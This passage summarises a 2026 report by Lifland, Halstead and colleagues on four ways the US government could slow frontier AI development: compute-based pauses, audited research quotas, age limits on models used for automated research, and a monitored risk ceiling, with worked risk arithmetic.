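The alternative is to keep several companies and give a regulator enough access to act almost as fast as they do. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes four options for the US government, in rough order of difficulty. The first is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers.

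Their second option allows some research. A company might have to use at least 70% of its computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. With 100,000 chips, it could use no more than 5,000 to improve its models' capabilities. Auditors with extensive access to the company's systems would check the shares. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%, so disguising capability research as safety work would mean giving it to competitors. Auditors therefore would not have to judge which projects count as safety research. Officials would measure capabilities regularly and adjust the percentages, which would shorten the process delay if the law let them do so without a new statute.

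The third option, an alternative to the second, limits which models companies may use to automate AI research. The limit could be a minimum age, perhaps nine months from the end of training. At the four-month doubling rate, a nine-month-old model would be a little over two doublings behind the newest. An auditor can check a date much more easily than a capability score, and the limit advances automatically as models age.

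The last option is a limit on risk. Independent assessors would estimate how much risk each company was creating, and the government would require each company to stay below the limit. Lifland and colleagues think this would be the best system if the government ran it well. Companies would have a reason to adopt safer methods even if those were ten times less efficient, and could move faster when they had strong evidence of safety. Because the rule would specify an outcome, it would also go out of date slowly.

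But the limit would be hard to set, and the risk would be even harder to measure. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. If a company used the full allowance every month, the risk over a year would be 1 − 0.99^12, or 11%. If five companies did so independently, it would be 45%. A tolerable limit would have to be far lower, and nobody can yet tell a monthly risk of 0.01% from one of 0.1% with any confidence. The estimates would rest on judgement, which Lifland and colleagues concede makes the system more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government than their simpler options.
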